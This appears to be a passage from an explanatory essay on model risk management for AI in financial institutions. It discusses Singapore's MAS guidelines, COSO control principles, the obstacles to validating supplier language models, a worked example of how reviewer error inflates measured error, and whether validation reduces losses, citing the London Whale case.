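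Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes the next two steps, a consultation on guidelines in November 2025 and a toolkit in March 2026. MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms may adapt them to their level of risk. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) explains that firms remain accountable for AI that suppliers develop or run for them.

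The guidelines are not yet in force. The requirements on oversight apply from 7 October 2027 and those on controls throughout a system's life from 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents. Singapore has answered the question of scope that the US left open, but it is too early to know whether its approach works.

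### Seventeen principles from accounting

Companies outside banking rarely have a model risk department. Many use the internal control framework from COSO, a group of American accounting and auditing associations. American listed companies commonly use this framework to assess their controls over financial reporting. Its 17 principles range from demonstrating integrity to correcting weaknesses, and COSO's February 2026 guidance adapts them to generative AI without adding a new framework.

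Some of the principles directly address the broken assumptions. Principle 16 requires ongoing or separate evaluations of whether controls are working, which gives a company that follows it a reason to keep testing a system after approval. Principle 11 covers general technology controls, including access limits, which work however a model behaves.

Other COSO principles still rely on the old assumptions. The ninth requires a company to identify and assess changes that could significantly affect its controls, but a company can't assess a supplier's update that it doesn't know about. The tenth, on choosing control activities, includes segregation of duties, which a company could satisfy on paper with two agents that share the same flaws. The seventeenth requires the company to report and correct weaknesses, which is hard when nobody can find a cause. COSO's approach keeps responsibilities familiar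 to auditors, but a company still has to decide how many trials to run, how different its checkers must be and when an approval expires.

### What validators need from a model

Model risk management also assumes that validators have a use with clear limits, information about the design, a version that stays the same long enough to examine, and an outcome to compare with the output. All of these are hard to get with a general-purpose model from a supplier.

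A credit formula has one purpose, and its developers choose the data and tests to suit it. A language model can draft letters, write code and decide refunds, and its supplier didn't build it for any one of these tasks. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of such multi-purpose systems. The bank can still define much of the intended use if it validates the whole learned system instead of the model inside it. The complaints agent has a limited set of tools and a €50 cap, so validators can describe what it is for. Morrison Foerster's summary suggests also recording what a system is not for, who may use it and when staff should suspend it. This doesn't work for a general assistant that employees can use for anything. The bank can limit the assistant's data and actions, but it can't validate every use that employees will think of.

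Information about the design is harder to get. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a supplier may not share its product's code, data or methods, but still advises the bank to understand the product's design and data. Under SS1/23, a bank should check that a supplier's model has been validated to the bank's own standard. A bank that rents a language model can rarely do either in full. Disclosure would only partly help. OpenAI had its own training records and still needed months to explain the goblins.

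The US guidance lets validators use other evidence, such as a comparison with another model. Such a comparison can be persuasive for a credit formula. But language models often make the same mistakes as each other, so validators should compare the agent with staff who haven't seen its answers.

A stable version matters because validation takes time. Suppose the bank runs 40 applications on one supplier's model and a full validation of each takes 15 working days. Validating them all once a year takes 600 days, or the work of about three people. If the supplier replaces the model three times a year, validation takes 1,800 days, or more than eight people. The bank can reduce this to 330 days, or one and a half people, by ranking the applications by importance, fully revalidating only the five riskiest after each replacement, and spending one day rerunning tests on each of the others.

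That plan depends on whether the bank finds out about each update and whether the tests for the 35 less important applications can show when one needs a full validation. The bank can agree on the tests and pass marks in advance, as medical device makers do in a predetermined change control plan.

Outcomes are the fourth difficulty. A borrower either repays or doesn't, but no later event settles whether a complaint about confusing advice deserved €20. The bank has to use a reviewer's judgement instead, and reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose the agent decides 2% of complaints wrongly, each decision is simply to refund or refuse, and the reviewer gets 5% of decisions wrong independently of the agent. They will then disagree on

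0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.8%

of complaints. The agent looks more than three times as bad as it is, and most of the disagreements are the reviewer's mistakes. If the agent's true error rate rises to 3%, disagreement rises only to 7.7%. The increase is slightly smaller than the true one and harder to distinguish from chance, so the bank needs three to four times as large a sample to detect it. A second reviewer for the disputed cases would remove many of the false alarms, at the price of more staff time.

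Some generative systems don't have this problem. If a bank uses a language model to extract the amount and date from an invoice, someone can check both against the document. Validators should therefore first determine whether a task has a checkable answer, because outcomes analysis can work much as before when it does.

### Does the discipline reduce losses?

The April guidance cites no evidence that model risk management reduces losses. The usual argument for it is based on the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how many investments could fall together, and American Banker's first opinion piece attributes part of the losses to a lack of independent challenge. This suggests that weak oversight is dangerous, but it doesn't show how much loss the 2011 guidance prevented.

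JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses in 2012 show that a bank can have a validation team and still approve a flawed model. The losses, about $6 billion, came from credit derivatives trades made in London. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7, the bank's reviewers approved a new model for measuring the risk of those trades. JPMorgan's own investigation later found that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, so the model understated the trades' volatility and therefore their risk.

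Validation does find faults, as the University of Michigan's test of Epic's first sepsis model did, but finding a fault prevents a loss only if somebody acts on it.

Measuring how model risk management affects losses would take a lot of data, because large model failures are rare. Suppose a bank without it suffers one such loss every ten years, and a bank with it suffers one every twenty. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 460 years of records from each group, such as ten years from each of 46 banks.

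No single bank can collect that much, but supervisors and associations that pool loss data might. The 2011 guidance may allow a natural comparison, because the FDIC adopted it only in June 2017. For six years it applied to banks under the Federal Reserve and the OCC but not to those under the FDIC. Researchers could compare losses at the two groups before and after 2017, but they would have to account for the FDIC mostly supervising smaller banks, which use fewer complex models.

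The new US guidance could make future comparisons harder. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that the agencies dropped detailed expectations about separate reporting lines, pay and validators' authority to challenge developers, and rely instead on broader principles. Banks' practices will probably vary more, so researchers will need to know what each bank does as well as which guidance applied to it.
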